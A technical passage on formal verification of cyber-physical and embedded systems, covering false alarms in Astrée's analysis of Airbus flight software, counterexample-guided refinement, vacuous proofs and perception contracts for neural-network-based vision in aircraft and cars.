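Such a simple model can work because the requirement concerns only the arithmetic inside the computer. A proof that the aircraft never stalls would need to model how the aircraft responds to the controls, because if sensor readings could jump freely, the model would include flights that no aircraft could make.

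Blanchet and colleagues developed Astrée on a program of 132,000 lines that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they expected every alarm to be false. Their original analyser produced 1,200 alarms. Refining it reduced the number to 11, and to three on some versions of the program. They note that if even 5% of the checks in a program of this size gave false alarms, dismissing them by hand would take several person-years.

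Engineers at Airbus then applied Astrée to a program of about 200,000 lines. Delmas and Souyris describe in *Astrée* how they reduced the alarms from 467 to 327, then to 11, and finally to zero.

The first reduction concerned a small routine that appears many times in the program. For an input between about −5,000 and 6,700, Astrée calculated an output between −1 million and 1.4 million. When another copy of the routine processed that output, the range grew to include every number the computer could store. The cause was widening, a technique that enlarges a growing range in large jumps so that the analysis of a loop finishes. The developers added an option to widen less often, which removed all the alarms related to this routine.

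Most of the other alarms came from a function that looks up two neighbouring entries in a table and divides by the difference between them. In the case the engineers examined, neighbouring entries always differed by more than one. Astrée kept a range for each entry but did not track which entries were neighbours, so it allowed a difference of zero. The engineers added an instruction to analyse each table position separately. After the next run, 11 alarms remained.

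These improvements did not change the sensor input ranges. For more than 450 of the 467 alarms, the environment model was already tight enough, but the analysis was too imprecise to use it. Tighter sensor limits would have required more evidence and might have removed only a few alarms.

At least one of the last 11 alarms was real. The program checks that two hardware registers each hold at least 25, then reads them again and divides by their sum. The environment may have changed the registers between the two reads, and if both have fallen to zero, the program divides by zero. A model that kept each input constant during a cycle would have missed this error.

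Lahiri and colleagues searched a Windows driver for the same kind of error, in which an attacker can change a value between two readings to gain access to protected memory. The software found eleven cases, including one that security testers had already found by hand.

### Damping that the analysis can use

Feedback can make a coarse model sufficient if it damps disturbances, as in the earlier example of a state that halves at every step. However, the analysis must store sets in a form that lets it detect the damping. Aircraft software contains many digital filters, which smooth a signal by combining each new reading with previous outputs. A simple one might follow the rule

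y(k+1) = 1.5·y(k) − 0.7·y(k−1) + w(k), with −b ≤ w(k) ≤ b,

where y is the output and w is the contribution of the new reading. Starting from zero, the output never gets further than about 9.3b from zero, whatever the readings do.

A tool that stores only a range for each variable cannot prove any limit on the output. If the last two outputs lie between −M and M, the tool must allow the next output to be as large as 1.5M + 0.7M + b, which is more than twice M. With b = 1, the calculated range exceeds the largest single-precision number after about 140 steps, or 1.4 seconds at 10 milliseconds per step.

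The tool can prove a limit if it also tracks the quantity

Q(k) = y(k)² − 1.5·y(k)·y(k−1) + 0.7·y(k−1)².

Without a new reading, each step multiplies Q by exactly 0.7, and so multiplies its square root by about 0.837. A new reading adds at most b to the square root. If the square root starts at zero, it therefore never exceeds b/(1 − 0.837), or about 6.1b. The pairs of outputs that satisfy this limit form an ellipse, inside which y is less than 14b from zero. This is looser than the true limit of 9.3b, but any finite limit may be enough to rule out an overflow.

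Blanchet and colleagues added ellipses of this kind to Astrée. Souyris and Delmas report in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that early versions produced many false overflow alarms where several filters followed one another, and that the new method removed all of them.

A counter that increases by one at every tick has no damping, so it will eventually overflow, however well the tool analyses it. Assuming a maximum running time solves this problem. Delmas and Souyris set it to 3.6 million ticks, which is ten hours at 10 milliseconds each. A common 32-bit counter can reach about 2.1 billion, which would take 248 days. The proof therefore covers a computer that restarts before each flight, but not one that stays on for a year.

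### Assessing a new problem

The easiest advance check is whether the environment can cause a failure whatever the system does. If it can, no analysis will produce a proof. Windows can refuse every request from a driver, but it can't make the driver acquire a lock twice. Other road users, however, can surround a car and hit it whatever the car does.

In aircraft collision avoidance, whether a coarse model is enough depends on how tightly it limits the other aircraft's motion. Suppose two aircraft at the same height will pass each other in 20 seconds, and one of them climbs at 8 metres per second. If the model allows the other to climb at no more than 3 metres per second, they will be at least 100 metres apart in height when they pass. If both can climb and descend at 8 metres per second, the second aircraft can match every manoeuvre of the first, so no advice to the first pilot is provably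 safe. The modeller then has to limit the second aircraft more tightly, for example by assuming that its pilot does not steer towards a collision.

A few simulations with extreme disturbances can reveal such problems with little effort. If a permitted disturbance makes the system violate its requirement in simulation, a better verification tool won't help, and the modeller must change the disturbance limits, the requirement or the system. Passing the simulations doesn't prove that the system meets its requirement, but it makes a full analysis more worthwhile.

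The requirement also needs some margin. The thermostat had plenty because it tolerates a much wider range of heat losses than the owner expected. Lin and colleagues' taxiing aircraft had almost none at high coverage, where slightly wider error limits made the proof fail. The margin must cover both the unreal behaviour in the model and the error added by the analysis. In the Airbus program, the sensor-driven values were in the thousands and the overflow limit was about 3.4 × 10³⁸, but repeated widening in the analysis used up the whole margin.

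Rules for drivers have no numerical margin, but most depend on very little information. Ball and colleagues found that SDV needed to track an average of only eight true-or-false facts at each point in a driver. The rules also need no damping, because the environment's earlier choices matter only through those few facts. The approach works less well when a rule depends on more information. According to Ball, Levin and Rajamani, the engine could not in practice prove properties that depend on linked data structures in memory.

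The analysis may fail to finish even when the interface is narrow. Akintunde and colleagues tested collision-avoidance networks with an interface about as simple as a driver's, and the verification time still rose steeply with each extra second of flight. A network that reads camera images has a far wider interface.

The figures for SDV and Astrée probably make coarse models look more effective than they would be on a new problem. Specialists improved both tools for years on the same families of programs, and projects that give up because of false alarms seldom publish how many they had. Delmas and Souyris warn that any change to the analysed program may bring back more false alarms than engineers can remove, in which case the supplier has to adapt the analyser again.

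## Reading a failed proof, or one that succeeds too easily

When a proof fails for a safe system, there are three possible causes, which can occur together: an environment model that allows too wide a range of behaviour, a set calculation that is too loose, and a component model that is too coarse. The tool's output often looks the same in all three cases, but each cause needs a different repair.

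### Three causes of a false alarm

For the state that halves at every step, with pushes of up to 2, the environment model allows too much because it leaves out the alternating signs of the real pushes. For the square that turns by 45 degrees, the cause is the wrapping effect, and the repair is to store the sets in a better form.

The thermostat illustrates the remaining cause. Suppose the modeller replaces its exact rule with a summary: the heater is on below 19.2 °C, off above 20.8 °C, and could be either in between. This is a valid over-approximation, since the real thermostat switches at 19.5 and 20.5 °C. But the summary allows the heater to be off at 19.2 °C, and a loss of 0.3 degrees then takes the room to 18.9 °C. The limits on the heat loss are right and the arithmetic is exact, so only a more precise description of the thermostat will help.

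Neural networks often cause this problem, because a tool usually replaces the network with a range of possible outputs. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early attempts to combine networks with reachability tools often had large over-approximation errors.

The causes can also make each other worse, since a wide disturbance set produces large reachable sets, on which linear approximations are less accurate.

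### An order for the tests

It makes sense to run the cheap tests first and to leave until last the one repair that can make a true model false.

Simulation is a good start because it runs the actual controller and computes no sets. If a simulated run fails, the engineer only has to decide whether the disturbance that caused the failure could really occur. For the halving state, that means deciding whether the environment can push three times in the same direction.

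If simulation finds no failure, the engineer can set the disturbance to zero and repeat the proof. Where zero makes no sense, as with heat loss, the engineer can use a single typical value. If the proof still fails, tightening the limits around that value will not make it succeed. If it succeeds, the engineer can widen the disturbance set step by step to find the largest set for which the proof still works. For the halving state, the limit is 1.5, which is less than the real pushes of 2. Even if the proof succeeds at zero, the set calculation may still have caused the original failure, because its errors may grow with the disturbance.

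For a system that uses a camera, the engineer next replaces the network's estimates with the true values, keeps the other disturbances, and tries the proof again. If it now succeeds, either the limits on the perception errors are too wide for this controller or the tool's summary of the network is too coarse. Running the network on many sample inputs can help show which. If the outputs fill most of the range that the tool computed, a finer summary won't help much. In Lin and colleagues' taxiing aircraft example, the proof depended on the error limits, since without errors the aircraft settles on the centreline.

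If the tool produces a counterexample, the engineer can replay it in a more detailed model. The step where the replay fails shows which detail the original model is missing. Some reachability tools report only that the computed set overlaps the bad states, so there is no run to replay.

The next step is to tighten the calculation without changing the model. This can't exclude any real behaviour, so the only drawback is the extra computing time. *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues, 2022) automates this step for linear systems. The program computes a set that contains every reachable state, and a bound on how far that set extends beyond the true reachable set. Shrinking the computed set by this bound gives an inner approximation, which contains only states that the model can reach.

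Suppose the pushes on the halving state are at most 1.4, so the state can get almost 2.8 away from zero. If the program computes 3.2 with an error of at most 0.5, the true figure lies between 2.7 and 3.2, which doesn't show whether the state stays within the limit of 3. The program then repeats the calculation with a smaller error, and a result of 2.88 would prove safety. With pushes of up to 2, the program might compute 4.3 with the same error bound. The state can then get at least 3.8 away from zero, so the model certainly fails and a more accurate calculation is unnecessary.

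For a model of a space station module with 273 variables, the program proved one requirement in 4.3 seconds and refuted another in 10 seconds, after four rounds. It proved a planned path safe for an automated car in 64 seconds. Wetzlinger and colleagues note that if some variables have no uncertainty, the inner approximation is always empty, so the program cannot refute the requirement. For such cases, they suggest searching by simulation, which would also give the user a concrete failing run.

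This kind of refutation applies to the model, including any disturbances that cannot occur in the real environment. The remaining repair is to constrain the environment, which should be tried last because a wrong constraint can remove real behaviour from the model without triggering a warning. The evidence for a constraint should come from outside the proof, as it did when Lahiri and colleagues excluded priority levels that the processor does not have.

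### Refinement guided by counterexamples

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement automates the replay and the repair that follows. The tool starts with a coarse model and adds detail only where a spurious counterexample shows it is needed.

For example, a cooling unit might have a thermometer that shows levels 1 to 6. The unit starts at level 1 and must never reach level 6. At levels 1 to 3, the reading changes by at most one level a minute. At level 4 a cooler switches on, and the next reading is 3 or 4. At level 5 the cooler is too weak to control the temperature, and the next reading may be 4, 5 or 6. The unit is safe because it never gets from level 4 to level 5.

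The tool begins by merging levels 1 to 5 into one group, "normal", and calls level 6 "hot". One group can lead to another if any of its members can, so "normal" can lead to "hot" because level 5 can lead to level 6. The coarse model doesn't record which normal level the unit is at, so it allows the reading to jump from 1 to 6 in one minute.

Checking this model produces a counterexample with two states, "normal" and then "hot". The tool replays it by listing the detailed states that match each step. Only level 1 matches the first step. A minute later the level is 1 or 2, and neither is hot, so the counterexample is spurious.

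To remove it, the tool has to split the group in which the replay stopped, separating level 1, which the replay reached, from level 5, which leads to "hot". Levels 2, 3 and 4 could go with either. Clarke and colleagues' program puts such states with the one that leads onward, which gives the groups {1}, {2, 3, 4, 5} and {6}.

The tool then checks the new model and finds another counterexample, from 1 through the middle group to 6. The replay now stops at level 2, so the tool splits off level 2. It then splits off levels 3 and 4 in the same way. After four refinements, level 5 is alone in its group. The model can no longer reach it from level 4, and the proof succeeds.

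If the program had put the leftovers with level 1 instead, the first refinement would have given {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5} and {6}. Nothing in the first group leads to level 5, so one refinement would have been enough. Clarke and colleagues proved that finding the split with the fewest groups is NP-hard, so no known method finds the best split quickly in every case.

With finitely many states, the process always ends, because a group with one state can't be split. It doesn't always save much time, though. Clarke and colleagues compared their program with a model checker that simply dropped variables irrelevant to the requirement. On a design for a PCI bus, which connects the parts of a computer, their program took a total of 546 seconds and the other took 2,343, but on four smaller designs it saved at most about 100 seconds.

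The method removes only behaviour that the detailed model lacks. If the detailed model lets the thermometer jump from 1 to 6, the replay will succeed and the tool will report the counterexample as genuine. The tool cannot determine whether a real thermometer can make that jump.

### Smaller starting sets

Splitting the set of starting states is a simple way to tighten a calculation. Suppose a tool has to bound x·(1 − x) for every x between 0 and 1. The true maximum is 0.25. A tool that keeps only a range for each factor gets an upper bound of 1, because each factor can be as large as 1. If it treats x from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1 separately, the bound falls to 0.5 in each case. With four equal pieces, the largest bound is 0.375.

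The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of variables. Splitting the range of each of ten variables in two gives 1,024 pieces. Splitting also doesn't help when the model gives the environment too much freedom. The halving state, for example, starts from the single value 0, which can't be divided.

Delmas and Souyris describe a case where splitting on another quantity helped. A program at Airbus used a table of 52 entries, each giving a starting position and a number of items to read from there. Astrée added the largest starting position to the largest number of items, although they belonged to different entries, and raised an alarm that the program could read past the valid data. Analysing each entry separately gave an accurate bound on the sum, but the alarm disappeared only after Astrée's developers had also improved how it combines two kinds of constraint.

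### Working from both ends

A forward calculation finds states the system might reach, and a backward calculation finds states from which it might fail. Every state on a failing run belongs to both sets, so if the sets share no state at some step, the alarm is false.

In *Understanding the Origin of Alarms in ASTRÉE*, Rival gives the example of a short program that reads a number x and stores its absolute value in y. The program sets a flag if y is greater than 10, then asserts that whenever the flag is set, x is either below −10 or above 10. This assertion always holds, but a forward analysis that keeps a separate range for each variable loses the connection between x and y and raises an alarm.

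A backward analysis starts from the failure, in which the flag is set and x lies between −10 and 10. The flag implies that y was greater than 10. If x was positive, y was equal to x, so x was above 10. Otherwise y was equal to −x, so x was below −10. Both cases contradict the starting assumption, so no run can end in this failure.

If this doesn't settle the matter, Rival tries to prove that the alarm is true. The user fixes some of the inputs and repeats the forward analysis. If every run with those inputs ends in the error, the error is real, provided the environment can supply those inputs. Rival applied the method to early development versions of critical embedded programs, in which Astrée had raised five alarms. Two were consequences of others, and the remaining three were real errors. In one, an approximate trigonometric function could return a negative number, whose square root the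 program then took. The user never had to fix more than four inputs, and the longest investigation took a few hours instead of days.

Neural networks make the backward step much harder because the tool has to work out which inputs could have led to a given output. *BernBRS* (2026) describes this as notoriously difficult and less studied than forward analysis. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines forward and backward analysis for systems controlled by a neural network, and reports that this improves on existing methods.

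A state *may* reach a given set if at least one disturbance takes it there, and *must* reach it if every disturbance does. Suppose each step halves the state and then pushes it up or down by at most 2. Any state above 2 may exceed 3 at the next step, but only a state above 10 must do so. A safety proof has to show that no disturbances can take a starting state into the bad set.

The "must" states can also help with diagnosis. If a starting state must fail in the model, it fails under every permitted disturbance, so ruling out some of those disturbances can't prevent the failure. The engineer has to change the system, the requirement or the starting states.

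### Constraints that leave nothing to prove

Engineers who add constraints to silence alarms may eventually get a proof that gives no information about the system. In the simplest case, the constraints contradict each other. Suppose the owner of the living room takes a minimum heat loss of 0.25 degrees a minute from a builder's data sheet, and a maximum of 0.2 from measurements in mild weather. No loss satisfies both limits, so the model has no runs. Every statement about all its runs is then vacuously true, because there is no run to violate it. This includes the statement that the room never gets above −50 °C.

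A contradiction may also appear only in certain states. For example, a traffic model might forbid vehicles to stop, to reverse, or to enter a junction where others have priority. A vehicle that arrives at a junction without priority then has no permitted move, so the run ends there and the tool never examines the next second, in which a real driver might brake too late. As safeguards, engineers can use the tool to search for runs that last the full time and pass through the situations that matter, and can check that recorded behaviour satisfies the constraints.

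Constraints can also remove only the dangerous moves and leave the environment plenty of others. Chen and colleagues tried their learning method on two simulated robots that had to stay within communication range. With only a speed limit on the second robot, the falsifier easily found failures. After five rounds of learning, the constraints no longer allowed the second robot to drive straight away from the first at full speed, and the falsifier found no more failures. These constraints were reasonable in the experiment because the second robot's controller always drew it towards the first, but they would be wrong for a robot with a steering fault. Narrowing the lighting conditions in which a camera has to work carries a similar risk.

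### When the environment does all the work

Chechik, Gheorghiu and Gurfinkel's *Finding Environment Guarantees* studies properties that would hold for any component placed in the modelled environment, so the system plays no part in their proof. In the paper's example, a traffic light must eventually turn green whenever a waiting car trips a sensor. If a mistake in the environment model means that no car ever trips the sensor, this requirement holds for every controller, including one that always shows red.

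An older test looks for vacuity in the formula instead. A property is vacuous in this sense if changing some part of it doesn't affect the result. Researchers at IBM found this kind of vacuity in 20% of the properties they checked, and it always pointed to a problem. But Chechik and colleagues argue that later, more general versions of the test also flag harmless cases. For example, a light that turns green on a timer meets the requirement whether or not the sensor works, so the part about the sensor doesn't affect the result even though nothing is wrong.

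One way to find environment guarantees is to delete the component's rules, so that its outputs can take any value at any time, and check the property again. If a requirement on all runs still holds, the environment guarantees it without the component. This reverses the usual nondeterministic approach, since the system is now free and the environment keeps its rules. The thermostat's requirement no longer holds under this check. If the heater may do anything, it may stay on, and the room then gains at least 0.2 degrees a minute and soon exceeds 21 °C. The original proof therefore depends on the thermostat.

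Chechik and colleagues applied the test to a published model of TCAS II, a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and advises them to climb or descend. They treated the pilot's own aircraft as the component and the other aircraft as the environment. All four properties they checked held in the full model, and three still held after they deleted the component's rules.

Two of the three properties were that the advice is never ambiguous and that it never switches directly from a faster climb to a faster descent. Ensuring both is an essential duty of TCAS, but in the model they followed from the other aircraft's rules. Apparently the modeller had simplified away much of the logic that chooses the advice. The third property, about a change of direction by the other aircraft, held because of a hidden assumption that nothing in the environment can change without the component processing the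 change.

Only the fourth property, on how the system computes the strength of a manoeuvre, depended on the component. By flagging this property, the formula-based test could have led a user to look for a fault in the wrong place.

These results show faults in a simplified model, not in the equipment on aircraft. They suggest running the test early, since it took 4 to 6 seconds per property, compared with 21 to 41 seconds for the full check. But passing the test is weak evidence that the environment model is adequate, because a model can leave out important behaviour and still not guarantee the property on its own.

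### When to stop

A counterexample that the real system and environment can produce ends the investigation, because the system or the requirement has to change. The calculation needs no more work once an inner approximation reaches a bad state, and the constraints should stay as they are when nobody has evidence for tighter ones. Many investigations end because the time or budget runs out, with some cases unresolved.

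Suppose an engineer divides the starting states into 100 pieces and proves 95 of them safe. The proof is complete for those 95 pieces, under the stated limits on the environment. It does not mean that the system is safe with 95% probability, because the system may start in the other five pieces more often than in the rest, and those five may well be the dangerous ones. Nor does it mean that the five pieces are unsafe. If the operator can prevent the system from starting in them, the engineer can exclude them with an operating restriction.

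Even a single unresolved software alarm can weaken the rest of the result. After raising an alarm, Astrée analyses the rest of the program as if any run with that error had stopped there. Delmas and Souyris illustrate this with a program that writes to a four-entry array at a position between 0 and 10, and later divides by a variable x, which equals 1. Astrée warns about the array but not about the division. But writing outside the array could set x to zero, causing a division by zero. Until somebody resolves the first alarm, the absence of later ones guarantees nothing about runs in which that error occurs, so Delmas and Souyris insist on investigating every alarm.

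Some failed proofs cannot be fixed with more computation. Rival gives the example of a program that reads three positive whole numbers and asserts that x⁴ is never equal to y⁴ + z⁴. The assertion is true by a case of Fermat's last theorem, but an analyser that tracks only ranges and simple relations cannot express the reason. Someone has to supply the proof by hand, and until then the correct result is "inconclusive".

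## Replacing a perception network with the set of its possible outputs

A network that reads camera images is usually far too large for the tools that bound the output of a small one, and the images are hard to describe mathematically. Hsieh (2023), in *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, points out that the number of possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has about 362,000 digits. Nobody can write down which of those images show a lane. However, the car's true position in the lane and the network's estimate of it can each be described with a few numbers. Researchers therefore often treat the camera and the network as one component that turns a true position into an estimated one. In the model, they replace this component with a set of estimates from which the environment may choose. The difficulty is deciding how large the set should be.

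### When the estimate can be anything

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) starts with the largest possible set, which contains every estimate. It models an aircraft that taxis by camera, much like the one Lin and colleagues analysed. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and point within 35 degrees of it. The coarsest version of the model divides the taxiway into three bands (left, centre and right) and the heading into three ranges (left, straight and right). The controller reads an estimated band and heading, then commands the aircraft to turn left, turn right or go straight.

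With perfect estimates, the model is safe. This check is weak at this scale because the aircraft starts in the centre band pointing straight ahead, and the controller keeps commanding it to go straight, so it never leaves its first cell.

If the estimates can be arbitrary, two wrong ones are enough to cause a failure. If the first places the aircraft in the right band when it is in the centre, the controller turns left, and the aircraft enters the left band pointing left. If the second estimate is the same, the controller turns left again and the aircraft exceeds the heading limit.

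This failed proof is not evidence about any particular network. The model contains no information about any network, so the result would be the same for an excellent network and a random number generator.

### The weakest assumption that keeps the system safe

Păsăreanu and colleagues use the failed proof to compute the weakest assumption, a rule about sequences of estimates that a network satisfies exactly when the system containing it is safe. Seshia and colleagues suggested looking for assumptions of this kind about the environment in general. Păsăreanu and colleagues' algorithm has five steps and needs only the controller, the model of the aircraft and the safety requirement.

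1. Combine the controller with the aircraft model, and add an error state that the model enters whenever it violates the requirement. Hide everything except the true states and the estimates.
2. Find the states from which the model can reach the error before the network produces another estimate. Count these as errors too, because the network can no longer prevent the failure.
3. Merge the states that the same visible sequence could lead to. If any member of a merged state is an error, count the whole merged state as an error.
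4. Where the model never produces some event, add a step to a harmless extra state, so that the assumption doesn't restrict situations that cannot arise.
5. Delete the error state and every step into it. The sequences that remain are the ones the assumption allows.

The result can be turned into rules for individual images. Suppose the aircraft is in the right band, at least 2.7 metres from the centreline, and pointing right by more than about 12 degrees. Only a left turn keeps it safe. Three estimates make the controller turn left: right band and pointing right, right band and pointing straight, or centre band and pointing right. The network may therefore misjudge the band by one step or the heading by one step, but not both. An ordinary accuracy test would mark two of these three acceptable answers as wrong.

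If a network satisfies all such rules, it satisfies the assumption. Nobody can prove that a large network satisfies them for every possible image, but engineers can test whether it does. The industrial partner in the study also uses the rules to help write requirements for the network.

Step 1 can also hide the true states. The resulting assumption concerns only the estimates, so software could monitor it during operation. It is at least as strict as the version that includes the true states, and for some systems it allows no sequence of estimates. For the taxiing aircraft, the assumption is much smaller than the model of the controller and aircraft. The coarsest model, with three bands, has 99 states, and its assumption has 7. With 101 bands, the model has 92,709 states, and the assumption has 301 and took 82 seconds to compute.

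In all seven versions that Păsăreanu and colleagues tried, the number of states in the assumption equals the number of combinations of band and heading, minus two. In the coarsest version, the aircraft can never reach two of the nine combinations, and the assumption has one state for each of the others. The assumption can track the aircraft this closely because every command in the model has exactly one effect, so the starting position and the estimates determine the commands, and these determine the true position. If the model included gusts of wind, the same information would no longer determine the true position, and step 3 would make the assumption stricter.

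Păsăreanu and colleagues also estimated how likely a real network is to violate the assumption. They took error rates from 11,108 images, using a method from their earlier *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023). For both versions of the network they tried, the probability of a violation approached 1 as the number of steps grew, though much more slowly for the more accurate version. Almost any persistent error rate would make a violation nearly certain over a long enough run, so how quickly the probability rises is more informative than the value it approaches.

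The published error rates for one network allow a rough calculation of the probability of a violation. When the aircraft points straight ahead, the network estimates 30% of the time that it points left. The controller then usually turns right, which takes the aircraft into the right band, pointing right. There, the network breaks the rule described above 26% of the time. Counting every path, the probability of a violation within the first two steps is about 8%. One wrong turn in the model moves the aircraft a whole band sideways, but a real aircraft would take many camera frames to move that far, so the 8% figure is not a forecast for one.

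### Perception contracts

The weakest assumption does not depend on how any actual network behaves. A perception contract must hold for the network and also be strong enough for the proof. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) describes such contracts as assumed bounds on the accuracy of a vision-based estimate that are sufficient to verify the whole system.

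*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines a perception contract as follows. Let o(x, e) be the network's estimate when the true state is x and the surrounding conditions, such as lighting, are e. A perception contract M assigns a set of estimates M(x) to each true state x and satisfies two conditions.

- **Conformance:** o(x, e) belongs to M(x) for every state x and every condition e in the stated ranges.
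- **Correctness:** the system meets its requirement from every permitted starting state if each estimate can be any member of M(x).

Together, the two conditions imply that the real system meets its requirement. However, enlarging M(x) makes it easier for a network to conform but harder for the proof to succeed. If M(x) contains every estimate, any network conforms, but the proof fails, as it did for the taxiing aircraft. The proof is most likely to succeed when M(x) contains only the true value, but no real network conforms to that set.

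In the thermostat example, the contract can allow only a small measurement error. Suppose the thermometer may read up to E degrees too high or too low, so that M(T), the set of possible readings at true temperature T, is the interval from T − E to T + E. The heater may stay off at a reading of 19.5 °C when the room is really at 19.5 − E. The room can then lose 0.3 degrees before the next reading, so it stays at or above 19 °C only if E is at most 0.2. The heater may also stay on when the room is really at 20.5 + E, and the room can then gain 0.4 degrees, so it stays at or below 21 °C only if E is at most 0.1. The contract is therefore correct only for E up to 0.1, and a thermometer that is sometimes wrong by 0.2 degrees doesn't conform to it.

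A contract that varies with the state can allow much larger errors. If the room is between 19.3 and 20.6 °C, it will stay within its limits for the next minute whether the heater is on or off, so the thermometer may show anything. Below 19.3 °C the reading must be under 19.5, and above 20.6 °C it must be over 20.5. A thermometer that is off by one degree at 20 °C but accurate to 0.1 degrees outside the 19.3 to 20.6 °C range would satisfy this contract, though it would fail any correct contract with a fixed E.

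Conformance has to hold in every state that the real system reaches, and the purpose of the proof is to find those states. The proof avoids circularity by starting with a generous guess at their range. If conformance holds throughout that range, and the system with M in place never leaves it, then the real system can't leave it either. The real system starts inside the range, so its first estimate belongs to M and its next state is one that the proof covers. The same argument applies at every later step.

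### Building the largest set that is still safe

In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) construct the set so that no estimate in it leads the controller to violate its requirement, then measure how well the network's outputs fit the set. They studied a simulated electric car that keeps to its lane using LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings. They divided the car's possible positions and headings into cells and collected at least 300 images for each cell. In each cell, linear regression predicts the network's typical estimate from the true value, which allows for any consistent bias. An optimisation program then looks for the estimate closest to the typical one that would lead to a violation. The set contains all estimates closer to the typical one than this violating estimate.

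Hsieh and colleagues confirmed the result by using a program verifier to check the controller's C code, with the sets in place of the camera and network. They then measured the sets' coverage on test images. With 160 cells, coverage was above 90% in several cells. Hsieh later reported that, with a probability of at least 0.9, coverage was above 90% for parts of the range. The probability accounts for the limited number of samples.

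Coverage was very low in the middle of the lane, where a car is safest. To prove that the car stays in its lane, Hsieh and colleagues required that its tracking error never increase from one step to the next. A car that is exactly centred has no error, so even the slightest misjudgement increases it, and the safe set shrinks to almost nothing. The low coverage therefore reflects the choice of requirement, not a weakness of the network. A farm robot that steers between rows of crops produced the same pattern.

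Smaller cells gave higher coverage, because one unfavourable state no longer limited the set for a large area. Coverage also rose when Hsieh and colleagues tested only on two-lane roads instead of a mix of two-, four- and six-lane roads.

They warn against reading coverage as the probability that the car is safe, because their test images came from positions and conditions drawn uniformly from the chosen ranges, and a real car does not spend equal time in all of them.

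### Narrowing the conditions until the proof succeeds

Li and colleagues instead start by setting the coverage that the contract must achieve, then restrict the conditions until the contract is also correct.

Their program samples states and conditions and runs the real perception software on them. It fits a centre for M(x) by regression, and a radius large enough to include the chosen share of the estimates. It then computes the reachable sets with M in place of the software. If these always stay inside the allowed region, the program stops. If the reachable set lies entirely outside the region at some time, the program reports a counterexample. If it lies partly outside, the program splits the set of starting states, discards some of the conditions, and fits a new contract to the remaining conditions. It discards conditions in which the estimates are far from the truth, but always keeps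 a chosen normal condition.

In the first study, a simulated aircraft descends towards a runway from 2.3 kilometres away and a height of 120 metres. A network finds key points on the runway in each camera image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position and direction. The aircraft must stay within a series of shrinking boxes. The conditions are the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun. In the second study, a simulated drone flies through a sequence of gates in varying fog and light, using software that combines each image with earlier ones.

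| | Landing | Drone racing |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 6 | 12 |
| Target coverage | 90% | 70% |
| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
| Coverage of the final contract | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Simulated runs in certified conditions that met the requirement | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Coverage during those runs | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Simulated runs in other conditions that failed | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

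Li and colleagues set the lower target for the drone because its perception software is very sensitive to the conditions. They used Hoeffding's inequality to choose the number of samples, which gave about 34,000 for the landing (they used 40,000) and 5,756 for the drone.

The runs in the discarded conditions suggest that the refinement mostly removed real hazards rather than harmless situations that couldn't be proved safe. Some of these hazards are hard to guess. The landing software worked badly in dim light, but it also failed at close to normal brightness when the sun was at certain angles, because glare hid the key points. In moderately dim light, sun from the same angles helped the software.

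The method can also find failures. When Li and colleagues widened the range of starting heights from 118–122 metres to 100–140 metres, the program reported a group of starting states and conditions as a counterexample. All 30 simulations from that group violated the requirement. The simulations were needed because the argument that a reported counterexample is real also assumes full conformance.

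### Correcting estimates with a contract

A contract gives the estimates that a true state could produce, but a system in operation has an estimate and needs to know which true states could have produced it. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, studied a real quadcopter that uses a camera to find its landing pad. They trained a small network to turn each estimate into an ellipsoid that should contain the pad's true position. If the ellipsoid is too large, the quadcopter moves closer and measures again. It landed within the permitted 10-centimetre square in all ten trials, whereas a version that relied on its first estimate succeeded only once.

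In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) apply the idea to a car following another car in a driving simulator. Their correction software works out which states could have produced the current estimate, picks the most dangerous of them, and gives the controller the values it would observe in that state. For example, if the car ahead could be 20 to 30 metres away, the controller acts as though it were 20 metres away.

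Miao and colleagues tested three controllers on three roads in six kinds of weather, for a total of 54 scenarios. With true values in place of estimates, the car was safe in all of them. With the perception networks, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear weather. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, or 73%, and the corrected runs took on average only 2.8% longer than runs with perfect perception. Each controller had 15 failed scenarios, and the correction made all 15 safe for one controller, 12 for another and only 6 for the third.

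Their theorem guarantees that the corrected system is always safe if the true state is always among those the software considers. This condition held for 91.2% of the test data. Miao and colleagues examined the logs of the 12 remaining failures and found that the condition had been violated in each. That is consistent with the theorem but doesn't fully explain the failures. Almost 9% of the test data fell outside the sets, so many of the successful runs probably violated the condition too.

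The theorem also assumes that an action that is safe in a dangerous state is safe in every less dangerous one. This is reasonable for the distance to the car ahead, since braking that is enough at 20 metres is also enough at 30. It is harder to justify for the position in the lane. If the car could be 0.9 metres to the right of the centre or 0.8 metres to the left, the first position is more dangerous, and the car should steer left there. But if the car is actually on the left, steering left takes it towards the edge of the lane.

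### What partial conformance leaves unproved

By definition, a perception contract requires every estimate to conform, but none of these studies achieved that with a real perception system. The proof therefore covers only runs in which every estimate stays inside the contract.

In the landing study, runs that stayed within the contract throughout may have been rare. The 30 simulations in certified conditions produced about 30,000 estimates, of which roughly 410 fell outside the contract, an average of almost 14 per landing. Unless a few landings accounted for nearly all of these, the proof did not apply to most of the runs. One aircraft left the computed reachable set, though it still met the requirement. The evidence that the landings were safe therefore comes largely from the simulations themselves, and 30 successes in 30 runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up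 to almost 10%.

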